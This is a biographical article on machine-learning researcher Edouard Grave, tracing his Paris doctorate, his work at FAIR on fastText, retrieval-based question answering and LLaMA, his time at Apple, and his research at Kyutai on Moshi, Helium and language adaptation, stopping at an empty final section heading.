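# Edouard Grave: career and research from his Paris doctorate to Meta and Kyutai

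## Who is Edouard Grave, and where has he trained and worked?

Edouard Grave (spelled Édouard in many of his papers) is a French researcher in machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He works at Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris. He previously worked at Apple and at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), where he co-led work on the fastText library and the first LLaMA model.

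Most of his work concerns language models, which learn to predict text, usually one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. The tokenizer is a separate program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words used in similar ways get similar lists. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count measures the model's size. The vocabulary can account for a large share of them, such as 22 percent in Google's Gemma 2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, according to *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026), which Grave co-wrote. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on general text. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained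 parameters for others to download, under terms that vary.

### Studies in Paris

According to Kyutai's launch press release (2023), Grave graduated from École polytechnique, the engineering school outside Paris, with an MSc in machine learning and computer vision, and then took a doctorate in computer science at Université Paris VI. Kyutai gives no years, but by September 2011 he was already publishing from Sierra, a research team of Inria (the French national institute for computer science) at the École Normale Supérieure.

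The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Edouard Grave* entry dates the doctorate to 2014 and lists the university under its formal name, Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie. His advisors were Guillaume Obozinski and Francis Bach, who had both co-written the 2011 paper. The thesis, *A Markovian approach to distributional semantics*, has two independent parts, and its title fits only the first.

### The thesis, first half: word meaning from syntax

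Distributional semantics rests on the observation that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts, so that a program can learn something about meaning from raw text alone. Grave's model does this with hidden classes. Suppose that every word in a sentence belongs to one of K classes, which nobody has labelled. In an ordinary hidden Markov model the class of each word depends on the class of the word just before it, and the class in turn fixes how likely each word of the vocabulary is. Grave swapped the preceding word for the grammatical parent. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, so in "the dog that bit the postman barked" the tree joins "dog" to "barked", whereas a chain would join "postman" to "barked". Writing w for the words, c for their classes and π(i) for the parent of word i, the probability of a sentence together with its classes is

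p(w, c) = ∏ᵢ p(cᵢ | c_π(i)) · p(wᵢ | cᵢ)

where the word at the root of the tree, having no parent, draws its class from a starting distribution.

The classes are never observed, so the standard way to estimate these probabilities is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates two steps. The first computes how probable each class is for each word, given the current estimates. The second re-estimates the model as if those probabilities were counts. Plain EM goes through the whole corpus before every update, while the online version updates after a small batch of sentences, which makes training on a large corpus practical. The first step also passes messages along the branches of the tree. Computing these messages exactly takes on the order of K² operations per branch, so Grave used approximate ones to keep inference efficient.

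The model gives each word a list of K probabilities, one for each class, which is in effect a word vector whose entries have a meaning. The published version, *A Markovian approach to distributional semantics with application to semantic compositionality* (Grave, Obozinski and Bach, 2014), shows an advantage of this design. A word has one list in isolation and another inside a particular sentence, and a reader can compare the two directly because they cover the same classes. An ambiguous word can therefore shift towards the sense that fits the sentence.

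In his thesis, *A Markovian approach to distributional semantics* (2014), Grave evaluated the lists by comparing them with human judgments of word similarity and by using them to sort words into categories. He also used them in two practical tasks: named entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in text, and supersense labelling, which assigns words to broad semantic types.

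### The thesis, second half: the trace Lasso

The other part concerns linear models and is unrelated to language. A linear model predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of p measured variables, with weights w₁ to w_p. With many variables and few observations, such a model fits noise. The usual remedy is to choose the weights that minimise the average prediction error plus λ·f(w), where f is a penalty on the weights and λ sets its strength.

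The two most common penalties use the L1 and L2 norms. The L1 norm, |w₁| + … + |w_p|, gives the Lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so also selects variables. This selection is known to be unstable when variables are strongly correlated, because the Lasso keeps one of two near-duplicates more or less at random. Ridge regression uses the square of the L2 norm, √(w₁² + … + w_p²). It is stable, but it shrinks all the weights without removing any variables. The elastic net adds the two penalties together, which introduces a second constant to tune, and it ignores which variables are correlated. The group Lasso handles correlated variables well if the analyst already knows the groups.

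Grave, Obozinski and Bach (2011), in *Trace Lasso*, proposed a penalty that adapts to the correlations by itself:

Ω(w) = ‖X Diag(w)‖∗

Here X is the data matrix, with one column per variable, and Diag(w) multiplies each column by its weight. The starred norm, called the trace norm, is the sum of the resulting matrix's singular values. It is meant to capture a model's complexity as the rank of X Diag(w), which is the number of independent directions the selected variables span, so two copies of the same variable count once. Minimising rank directly is intractable, and the trace norm is the standard convex substitute (convex means, roughly, that an optimiser cannot get stuck at a point that isn't the true minimum).

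Two variables are enough to see how it works. Let their columns have length one and let ρ be the inner product of the columns, so that ρ = 0 when they are orthogonal and ρ = 1 when they are identical. The matrix X Diag(w) then has two singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Their squares add up to w₁² + w₂², and their product is |w₁w₂|√(1 − ρ²). Since (σ₁ + σ₂)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2σ₁σ₂, it follows that

Ω(w) = √( w₁² + w₂² + 2|w₁w₂|√(1 − ρ²) )

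For orthogonal variables, the expression under the outer square root is (|w₁| + |w₂|)², so the penalty is |w₁| + |w₂|, the L1 norm. For identical variables, the last term is zero and the penalty is √(w₁² + w₂²), the L2 norm. With weights of 3 and 4, the penalty is 7 for orthogonal variables, 5 for identical ones, and about 5.95 at ρ = 0.9.

Grave and his advisors proved that, for any number of normalised variables, the penalty lies between the L2 and L1 norms. They also proved that the penalised problem has a single solution whenever the loss is strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is. The Lasso has no such guarantee when variables duplicate one another. They compute the solution by alternating between an eigenvalue decomposition and a reweighted least-squares problem. The evidence that the penalty works better in practice is thinner. Grave and colleagues report that it beats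 the elastic net and other rivals under strong correlation, but they tested it only on synthetic data, as did the thesis.

### Berkeley, Columbia and Facebook

Grave then held two postdoctoral posts in the United States, first at UC Berkeley and then at Columbia University, judging by the affiliations on his papers. The COLING paper of August 2014 and Grave (2014), *A convex relaxation for weakly supervised relation extraction*, from October of that year, both list him in Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department. By July 2015 he was at Columbia, where he wrote a paper with Noémie Elhadad. She may well have been his host, since she was his only co-author and also at Columbia, but co-authorship does not prove it. The two Berkeley papers don't indicate who hosted him there, because he wrote one alone and the other with his Paris advisors.

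Both of Grave's postdoctoral projects applied the convex methods from the second half of his thesis to the subject of the first half. One was on relation extraction, which means finding facts in running text, such as who founded which company. An easy way to get training data is to align a database of known facts with a collection of documents, but this leaves open which sentences state which facts. Grave used a convex formulation to address that ambiguity. The other project, described in *A convex and feature-rich discriminative approach to dependency grammar induction* (Grave and Elhadad, 2015), was on learning dependency trees without annotated examples. Most earlier methods for this relied on non-convex training, so their results depended on the optimiser's starting point.

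He joined FAIR soon afterwards. In September 2016 he was first author, with four colleagues, of *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (Grave, Joulin and colleagues, 2016), whose code is in Facebook's research repository. That puts his arrival between mid-2015 and September 2016. According to Kyutai's biography, he had spent eight years in corporate laboratories as of November 2023, which suggests he arrived in late 2015.

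*Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), a March 2018 paper by Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues on what neural networks learn about grammar, lists Grave at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in New York. Facebook (2015) had announced a Paris team in June 2015, to work alongside those in Menlo Park and New York. Two of Grave's co-authors, Piotr Bojanowski and Marco Baroni, are listed under FAIR Paris, so the affiliations evidently refer to specific offices. Grave returned to Paris later, by November 2023 at the latest, but it is uncertain whether he was still at Facebook when he did.

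### From Meta to Apple

By May 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook) had lost 11 of the LLaMA paper's 14 authors. Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, took that count from Business Insider and named the three who remained: Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar. Grave had therefore left. He worked at Apple between Meta and Kyutai. Kyutai's biography of him lists Apple's machine learning research group alongside FAIR, and *PaSS* (Monea, Joulin and Grave, 2023), which came out the month Kyutai launched, lists an Apple affiliation and email address for him.

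Grave's time at Apple was probably short. Meta introduced LLaMA in February 2023 and Kyutai opened that November, so if he was still at Meta when the LLaMA paper appeared, he spent at most nine months at Apple. Armand Joulin, his co-author on the LLaMA paper and the 2016 paper, also worked at Apple.

*PaSS* addresses how long language models take to generate text. A model that writes one token at a time has to read all its parameters from memory for each token, which takes up most of the time. Processing several tokens in one pass takes hardly longer than processing one. An existing technique, speculative sampling, takes advantage of this by having a small model draft a few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Its acceptance rule leaves the statistics of the large model's output unchanged, but the technique requires a second model with the same tokenizer.

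Monea and colleagues removed the second model. They added a few trained "look-ahead" tokens to the end of the input, so that one pass of the large model produces the next token and guesses at several tokens after it. A second pass checks the guesses. With L look-ahead tokens, two passes produce at most L + 2 tokens, so the speed-up is at most (L + 2)/2, or threefold for L = 4.

The measured gain was well below that. Using a re-implementation of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and the sampling setting that makes text most predictable, they cut the time to generate 512 tokens of code from 12.72 to 8.96 seconds, or about 30 percent. With an untrained placeholder in place of the look-ahead tokens, the time was 12.26 seconds, so nearly all the benefit came from training. Adding look-ahead tokens helped only up to a point, and generation was slower with eight than with six.

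A second paper, *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning* (Ge, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), lists Grave at Kyutai and Joulin at Google DeepMind, but four of its eight authors are at Apple and its data comes from Apple's own knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Grave most likely worked on the paper while at Apple and had moved by the time it came out in June 2024.

It is about how to update a model when facts change, for instance when a country gets a new head of government. One family of methods locates the parameters that hold a fact and rewrites them. Ge and colleagues compared two of these methods with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters frozen and trains a small set of additional ones. On 1,388 changed facts, the better locate-and-rewrite method, MEMIT, got 84.65 percent right, and 71.75 percent on rephrased questions. LoRA, applied throughout the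 model, reached 98.99 and 97.33 percent in under a third of the computing time. Ge and colleagues also measured how well an edited model answers questions about facts that had not changed, but they give no such score for either locate-and-rewrite method, which leaves an important gap in the comparison.

### Kyutai

Kyutai launched on 17 November 2023 at Station F, a start-up campus in Paris. Its first scientific team had six members: Grave, Alexandre Défossez, Hervé Jégou, Laurent Mazaré, Patrick Pérez (who became chief executive) and Neil Zeghidour. Four of the six had worked at FAIR, and Jégou was one of Grave's co-authors on the 2016 paper. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was still Meta's chief AI scientist, joined Kyutai's scientific committee.

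Kyutai's funding came from private donors. The telecoms group iliad and the shipping group CMA CGM each gave €100 million, and the third backer was Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Kyutai gave the total as nearly €300 million but did not itemise the rest. Scaleway, an iliad subsidiary, supplied the computing power.

Sources differ on who founded Kyutai. The press release gives the title "co-founders" to Xavier Niel of iliad, Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM and Schmidt, but the launch post by Kyutai's six researchers thanks the same three men as "founding donors". Later sources describe some of the scientists as founders. AI-Pulse's conference biography *Alexandre Défossez* calls Défossez a co-founder, and its *Laurent Mazaré* refers to Mazaré's "co-founding Kyutai". The speaker page *Alexandre Défossez*, from Les Rencontres Économiques, uses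 both "co-founder" and "founding member".

Grave was on stage with Défossez and Mazaré the same day, so if the title fits them, it fits him equally well. It would mean that he belonged to the original research team, not that he financed the laboratory. Kyutai's launch biography describes him only as a research scientist. The safest description is "member of the founding scientific team".

Some of that team have since taken on commercial work at Gradium, a company that turns Kyutai's speech research into products. Kyutai formed Gradium in 2025 and calls it its "first spin-off". Défossez is Gradium's chief science officer, but Grave is not among its founders.

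Grave was still at Kyutai in Paris in September 2026, when the tokenizer paper by Signe and colleagues listed it as his only affiliation. He is the last of the paper's four authors, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. The first two, Franck Signe and Hippolyte Pilchen, divide their time between Kyutai and French universities. The third is François Yvon of Sorbonne Université. The surname Yvon also appears in the catalogue record of Grave's 2014 thesis, in what looks like a list of examiners, so the two have probably known each other since Grave's doctorate.

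## What did he help build at Facebook AI Research?

Most of Grave's work at FAIR was on fast tools that turn words and short texts into vectors, question answering with retrieval, and the first LLaMA model. Retrieval means finding relevant passages in a document collection and giving them to a model as it answers. Armand Joulin co-wrote papers in all three areas, and Gautier Izacard co-wrote the main papers in the last two. Many of the scores below were records when the papers came out, between 2016 and 2023, but newer systems have since passed them.

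### fastText: word vectors from pieces of words

The fastText software library grew out of two July 2016 papers by Joulin, Grave, Piotr Bojanowski and Tomas Mikolov. Mikolov had earlier led the work on the skipgram model, which fastText's word vectors extend.

A skipgram model learns from which words appear near each other. Each word w has a vector u_w and a second vector v_w for when it appears as a neighbour. The score of a word w and a neighbour c is the inner product s(w, c) = u_w · v_c. Training raises the scores of pairs that are neighbours in the corpus and lowers the scores of pairs made with randomly picked words, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors.

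The weakness is that spelling plays no part. Most French verbs have more than forty inflected forms and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases, so many forms turn up too rarely for a model to learn a good vector for each. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, therefore built each word's vector out of vectors for the character sequences inside it. A note in the paper says that Bojanowski and Grave contributed equally. Their scoring formula is

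s(w, c) = Σ_{g ∈ G_w} z_g · v_c

where G_w is the set of character sequences in the word w, and z_g is the vector of the sequence g.

Bojanowski and colleagues use "where" as their example. They mark the beginning and end of the word with angle brackets, giving ‹where›, and split it into the three-character sequences ‹wh, whe, her, ere and re›. They add the whole word, ‹where›, as a sixth item, and the vector for "where" is the sum of the six items' vectors. The brackets distinguish the "her" inside "where" from the pronoun, which is written ‹her›. In practice they use all sequences of three to six characters, so "where" has fourteen sequences plus the whole word. A hash function assigns the sequences to two million slots, which caps the memory the model needs.

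They trained the model on Wikipedia in nine languages and compared it with word2vec, the standard skipgram software. The gains were largest in languages with many word endings or long compounds. On one German test of word similarity, the correlation with human judgments rose from 62 to 70 (out of 100), and accuracy on Czech grammatical analogies rose from 55.0 to 77.8 percent. The new vectors did slightly worse than word2vec's on common English words, and they scored more than four points lower on German analogies about meaning, where spelling helps less than it does with grammar.

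Character sequences also make it possible to compute a usable vector for a word that never occurred in training, which matters most when text is scarce. Trained on only 5 percent of the German Wikipedia, the model scored 66 on the same similarity test, while word2vec scored 62 when trained on all of it. The model trained somewhat more slowly than word2vec, processing 105,000 words per second on each processor thread compared with 145,000.

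### fastText: a fast classifier

The other half of fastText assigns labels to texts, such as a topic to a news story or a star rating to a review. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, kept the method as simple as they could. The program looks up a vector for each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages them, and passes the average to a linear classifier. The pairs recover a little of the word order that averaging throws away. Training minimises

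−(1/N) Σₙ yₙ log f(BAxₙ)

over N texts. Here xₙ records which words and pairs text n contains, A is the table of vectors, B holds the classifier's weights, f turns scores into probabilities, and yₙ is the correct label.

With k possible labels and vectors of length h, scoring every label takes on the order of k·h operations per text. Joulin and colleagues arranged the labels in a binary tree, with frequent ones near the top, which cuts this to about h·log₂k. For the 312,116 tags in their largest test, the tree requires about 18 decisions instead of 312,116 scores. Grave's paper that year on softmax approximation for GPUs addressed the same problem in language models.

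They tested the classifier on eight standard datasets against neural networks of the day. The strongest rival was a convolutional network with up to 29 layers. fastText was more accurate on one dataset, level on two and behind on five, never by more than 2.8 percentage points. The difference in speed was enormous. On the largest dataset, of Amazon reviews, one pass through the training data took fastText 10 seconds on an ordinary processor with 20 threads. The 29-layer network took seven hours on a GPU, and an older network that reads text letter by letter took five days. (Joulin and colleagues note that newer code could have made the older network about ten times faster.)

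The test with 312,116 tags involved predicting a photo's tags from its title and caption. fastText trained on 1.5 billion tokens in under 14 minutes, and its first guess was right 46.1 percent of the time. Tagspace, an earlier Facebook system, got 35.6 percent after training for five and a half hours. Joulin and colleagues concluded that tasks like sentiment analysis may be too easy to show what deep networks can do.

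### Sorting and cleaning the web

Grave was first author of *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018), the paper from the next large fastText project. He, Bojanowski and colleagues trained word vectors on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, which publishes snapshots of the web. They also wrote new analogy tests for French, Hindi and Polish, since few languages other than English had any.

Common Crawl mixes all languages together and much of it is junk. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, turned the group's method for sorting it into a general pipeline, with Joulin and Grave as the last two of seven authors. It has three steps:

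1. Remove duplicate paragraphs, such as menus and cookie warnings. Duplicates make up 70 percent of the text in a snapshot.
2. Identify each page's language with a fastText classifier that covers 176 languages, and discard the page if the classifier's score for its best guess is 0.5 or lower.
3. Score each page with a small language model trained on Wikipedia in that language. The better this model predicts the page, the more the page resembles Wikipedia.

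The pipeline removes English menus and warnings before identifying each page's language, because they appear on pages in many languages and make those languages harder to identify. It extracted 532 billion tokens of English and smaller collections in 173 other languages from the February 2019 snapshot.

Wenzek and colleagues checked the third step by training English word vectors on the best-scoring and worst-scoring thirds of the text. Vectors from the best third got 77.9 percent of analogies right, and those from the worst third got 62.0 percent. The score is therefore useful, but it penalises good text that is unlike an encyclopedia, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums. For this reason, the team sorted pages by score but did not delete the low-scoring ones.

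### Fusion-in-Decoder

By 2020, large language models could answer many factual questions from memory, but they needed billions of parameters to store the facts. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) let a smaller model look up the facts in Wikipedia. The paper lists both authors at FAIR in Paris, so Grave had moved back from New York by July 2020. Izacard was also affiliated with the École Normale Supérieure and Inria, where Grave had done his doctoral research.

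Their method, Fusion-in-Decoder, uses a network with two halves. The encoder turns input text into vectors, one per token, and the decoder consults those vectors as it writes the answer. It works as follows:

1. A search program picks 100 passages of 100 words each from Wikipedia.
2. The system joins the question to each passage and its title, which gives 100 separate inputs.
3. The encoder processes each input on its own, without access to the other 99.
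4. The system strings all the resulting vectors together into one long sequence.
5. The decoder writes the answer, drawing on the whole sequence at once.

Encoding the passages separately in step 3 greatly reduces computation. An encoder compares every token with every other token in its input, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Encoding n passages of L tokens together takes (nL)² comparisons, while encoding them separately takes nL², which is 100 times fewer for 100 passages. The model can still combine evidence from several passages in step 5.

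Izacard and Grave measured exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches an accepted one, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation. Their larger model, with 770 million parameters, scored 51.4 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 67.6 percent on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. RAG, a rival retrieval system that came out two months earlier, had scored 44.5 and 56.1 percent. GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, had scored 29.9 percent on Natural Questions without retrieval. However, it saw only a few examples of the task, while Izacard and Grave trained their model on the full training set.

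Comparing their system with T5, the model family they started from, is a fairer test of retrieval. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained to answer without retrieving passages scored 36.6 percent. Their 770-million-parameter version scored 44.1 percent even with a simple keyword search, and they estimated that the two systems needed about the same memory, including the space to store Wikipedia. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 100 added 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, whereas most systems that copied their answer out of a passage stopped improving at 10 to 20.

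### Atlas

Fusion-in-Decoder needed thousands of training questions and used an existing search program without changing it. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) addressed both limits. Izacard and Patrick Lewis, who had led the work on RAG, were joint first authors. Grave was the last of the ten authors, who also included Joulin and Sebastian Riedel.

Atlas has a retriever, which represents the question and every document as vectors and picks the documents whose vectors match best, and a language model that reads them by the Fusion-in-Decoder method. The difficulty lies in training the retriever when nobody has marked which documents are relevant. Izacard and colleagues used the language model as the judge. For a question q with the known answer a, they measured how probable the model found the answer when it read each document d_k alone, and scaled the results to add up to one:

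p_k ∝ p_LM(a | d_k, q)

They then trained the retriever to score each document in proportion to the probability of the correct answer given that document. If that probability is 0.6 with one document and 0.2 with another, the target scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The method also works on ordinary text, with hidden words in place of answers, and this joint pretraining proved crucial when few examples were available.

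The best-known result is on Natural Questions with only 64 examples, where Atlas, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4 percent and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, scored 39.6. The comparison is not quite equal, because Izacard and colleagues trained Atlas further on the 64 examples, while PaLM only had them in its prompt and had no documents to consult. When DeepMind's researchers gave their 280-billion-parameter model Gopher 50 passages from Google Search and 15 examples, it scored 38.4 percent, and Atlas scored 38.7 under the same conditions. Much of Atlas's advantage therefore came from retrieval itself, though Gopher needed 450 passes per question to get that close.

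Retrieval helped less on tasks other than factual recall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Atlas scored 47.9 percent with five examples per subject. That was higher than GPT-3's 43.9 percent but far below the 67.5 percent scored by Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

Atlas was also easy to update. On questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, it got 57.7 percent of the 2017 answers right with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Izacard and colleagues then swapped in a 2020 copy without retraining, and it got 53.1 percent of the new answers right. A T5 of similar size, which answered from its parameters alone, got only 12.1 percent right even on the 2017 answers. Grave's later work on knowledge editing, with researchers at Apple, tackled the same problem by changing a model's parameters instead.

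### LLaMA

With LLaMA, Grave and his colleagues returned to models that answer using only what is stored in their parameters, but with a new view of how large those models should be. In its Chinchilla work, DeepMind had studied how to train the best model with a fixed amount of computing power, and found that most models were too large for the amount of text used to train them. Its rule implied about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model.

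Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, pointed out that this rule leaves out the cost of running a model. Developers pay for training once but pay to run the model every time someone uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. If many people will use the model, it makes sense to train a small one for much longer than the rule recommends. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was still improving after training on a trillion tokens.

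| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 |

The ratios show that the argument applies mainly to the smaller models, since LLaMA-65B follows the Chinchilla rule almost exactly. Training LLaMA-65B took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs. Once trained, LLaMA-13B could run on a single GPU.

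Touvron and colleagues borrowed most of the network's design from GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo. Their data was more unusual, because they used only publicly available sources. Web pages from Common Crawl, cleaned with CCNet and its fastText language identifier, made up 67 percent of the training mix. C4, another cleaned version of Common Crawl, supplied 15 percent. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5 percent each, scientific papers 2.5 percent and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 percent. They describe only one of their two book collections as "in the public domain", which is a stricter standard than "publicly available".

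They compared LLaMA with the leading models on 20 benchmarks, using mostly the scores that the rival developers had published. Three of the benchmarks give a fair picture (all scores are percentages):

| Model | HellaSwag (common sense, no examples) | Natural Questions (64 examples) | MMLU (5 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | 78.9 | 29.9 | 43.9 |
| Chinchilla (70B) | 80.8 | 35.5 | 67.5 |
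| PaLM (540B) | 83.4 | 39.6 | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 79.2 | 31.9 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 84.2 | 39.9 | 63.4 |

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. LLaMA-65B matched or beat Chinchilla and PaLM on most tests of common sense and factual recall, but it trailed both on MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suggest that its training data included too few books and papers, 177 gigabytes compared with up to two terabytes for the other models. Brief training on instructions raised its MMLU score to 68.9 percent. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-65B scored below the 42.4 percent that Atlas had reached six months earlier with a sixth of the parameters and a collection of documents to search.

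"LLaMA: Open and Efficient Foundation Language Models" states that LLaMA-65B outperforms Minerva-62B, a version of PaLM specialised in mathematics, on a set of school maths problems. This is true when each model's answer is chosen by majority vote over many attempts, where LLaMA scored 69.7 percent and Minerva 68.5 percent. With a single attempt, Minerva scored higher, at 52.4 percent against LLaMA's 50.9 percent.

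### Grave's part in LLaMA, and what followed

The LLaMA paper does not specify each author's contribution. It gives contact addresses for Hugo Touvron, Thibaut Lavril, Izacard, Grave and Guillaume Lample, and lists Grave second to last, just before Lample. Both facts fit the description of him as a co-leader of the project. LLaMA also drew directly on his earlier work on fastText and CCNet.

Grave is not an author of *Llama 2* or *Code Llama*, although at least one online directory credits him with both. *Llama 2* (July 2023) does not list him as a contributor, but its acknowledgements thank him, Joulin, Lample and Timothée Lacroix as "members of the original Llama team who helped get this work started". Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) built the programming models in *Code Llama* on Llama 2. Their 26 authors include Alexandre Défossez, soon to be Grave's colleague at Kyutai, but not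 Grave.

By 2026 Meta called its newest models Muse. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

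## What has he worked on at Kyutai?

At Kyutai, Grave has worked mostly on text models, building small ones and finding more efficient ways to extend, update and run existing ones. He was also one of the main contributors to Moshi, a voice assistant that was the laboratory's first major release.

### Moshi

Voice assistants usually chain together a program that transcribes the user's speech, a language model that writes a reply and a program that reads the reply aloud. This takes several seconds, discards the speaker's tone of voice and forces both sides to take turns. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) replaced the chain with a single model that listens and speaks at the same time.

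Moshi starts from Helium, a text model with 7 billion parameters that the team trained on 2.1 trillion tokens of English. A separate program, Mimi, converts sound into tokens, at 12.5 frames per second and eight tokens per frame. Helium's network, after further training on audio, takes one step per frame and a smaller network fills in the tokens, so the large network runs 12.5 times a second instead of 100. At each step the model takes in two streams of audio, the user's and its own, and predicts the next frame of its own, which may be silence. Because both streams are always running, the two speakers can interrupt or talk over each other. Just before each piece of speech, the model also predicts the matching words as text tokens. The team named this technique Inner Monologue, and it makes the speech more coherent and factual. A frame lasts 80 milliseconds and the model delays the finer detail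 of the sound by one more frame, so the theoretical delay is 160 milliseconds. In practice it is about 200, compared with an average of 230 between human speakers.

The paper has eight authors, and a footnote lists Grave, Défossez, Mazaré and Zeghidour as equal contributors. According to The Decoder's *Kyutai releases Moshi an open source conversational AI assistant*, Patrick Pérez said that a team of eight had built the system in six months. Grave probably worked mainly on Helium, which is much closer to his earlier work than the audio components are. The team cleaned Helium's training data with fastText classifiers, much as CCNet had done. They wanted to keep good pages even if they looked nothing like an encyclopedia, so they used a classifier with nine categories, including science and humanities discussions from Stack Exchange, instead of comparing pages only with Wikipedia.

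Hibiki, a later system, also handles two streams of speech at once and translates French into English while the speaker is still talking, according to Kyutai's publications list, *Papers*.

### Helium 1

Helium 1, released in April 2025, is a smaller model than the one inside Moshi. According to Kyutai (2025), it has 2 billion parameters and covers the 24 official languages of the European Union. *Announcing Helium-1 Preview* (Kyutai, 2025), which introduced a six-language version in January, has the byline "Kyutai Team", and Kyutai named no individual authors for the full release either. Grave's part in the model is therefore undocumented, although Kyutai used fastText to clean its data and gave it an architecture very similar to Llama 2's.

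Kyutai trained Helium 1 by distillation, which means teaching a small model to reproduce the predictions of a larger one, in this case Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Nine-tenths of the way through, it made copies of the model and finished training each on a different kind of text, such as textbooks or encyclopedia articles. It then averaged the parameters of four versions, a technique known as a model soup:

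θ = (2θ_main + 2θ_books + θ_wiki + θ_multilingual) / 6

where θ stands for all the parameters of a model and θ_main comes from the original training run.

Kyutai reported the best results among models of similar size on tests in European languages. But about 60 percent of the training documents are in English, 8 percent in Spanish and 7 percent each in Dutch and French, which leaves roughly 18 percent for the other 20 languages.

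### Adding a language without losing English

Training one model on everything from the start is expensive, so developers often take an existing model and train it further on a new language. This finetuning tends to damage what the model had already learned. LoRA, the method Grave had studied with Apple's researchers, causes less damage, but the model also learns less because LoRA's changes merge into the existing parameters and add no capacity.

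Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2024), in *Neutral Residues*, started from adapters, which are new blocks of parameters that developers insert into a model whose original parameters stay frozen. Each new block runs alongside an existing one and adds its output to the result. If a block outputs zero on English text, the model treats English exactly as it did before. They encouraged this in two ways:

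1. A gate scales the output of each new block. It turns any negative signal into zero, so it can shut the block off completely.
2. A penalty discourages the blocks from producing output on English. The training objective is ℓ = ℓ_LM + α·ℓ_local, where ℓ_LM measures errors in predicting text, ℓ_local is the average size of the blocks' outputs on English text, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

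Developers rarely have the training data for someone else's model, so the researchers used English Wikipedia instead, making it 10 percent of the training text. They then added four languages, one at a time, to Google's Gemma 2B. The new blocks increased its size by 20 percent. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average score on English tests, followed by the average on tests in the new language.

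| Method | French | Danish | Hungarian | Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.2 / 44.6 | 53.2 / 38.1 | 53.2 / 33.1 | 53.2 / 35.2 |
| Finetuning | 49.8 / 49.9 | 47.2 / 42.8 | 45.9 / 38.5 | 46.4 / 39.2 |
| LoRA | 51.2 / 44.9 | 48.5 / 41.9 | 48.6 / 38.0 | 48.2 / 38.4 |
| Ordinary adapters | 52.8 / 46.0 | 50.9 / 42.3 | 52.0 / 38.4 | 47.8 / 37.7 |
| Neutral residues | 53.3 / 48.2 | 52.0 / 42.9 | 52.6 / 38.8 | 51.5 / 38.6 |

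On average across the four languages, finetuning gained 4.9 points in the new language and lost 5.9 in English. LoRA gained about 3 and lost 4.1. Neutral residues gained 4.4 and lost only 0.9.

Finetuning in smaller steps also reduces forgetting, so testing only one setting could make finetuning look worse than it is. Signe Talla and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, on a smaller, English-only model. At its best, finetuning scored 43.6 in French, but its English score fell from 47.0 to 38.9. Neutral residues matched that French score and scored 47.1 in English.

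The gate seems to matter more than the penalty. With the penalty alone, the smaller model scored 45.3 in English and 42.4 in French, because the blocks used much of their capacity to tell the two languages apart. With the gate alone it scored 46.4 and 42.8, and with both 47.1 and 43.6. The gain from adding the penalty to the gate may be partly noise, since some stronger penalties gave lower scores than no penalty.

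### Training in date order

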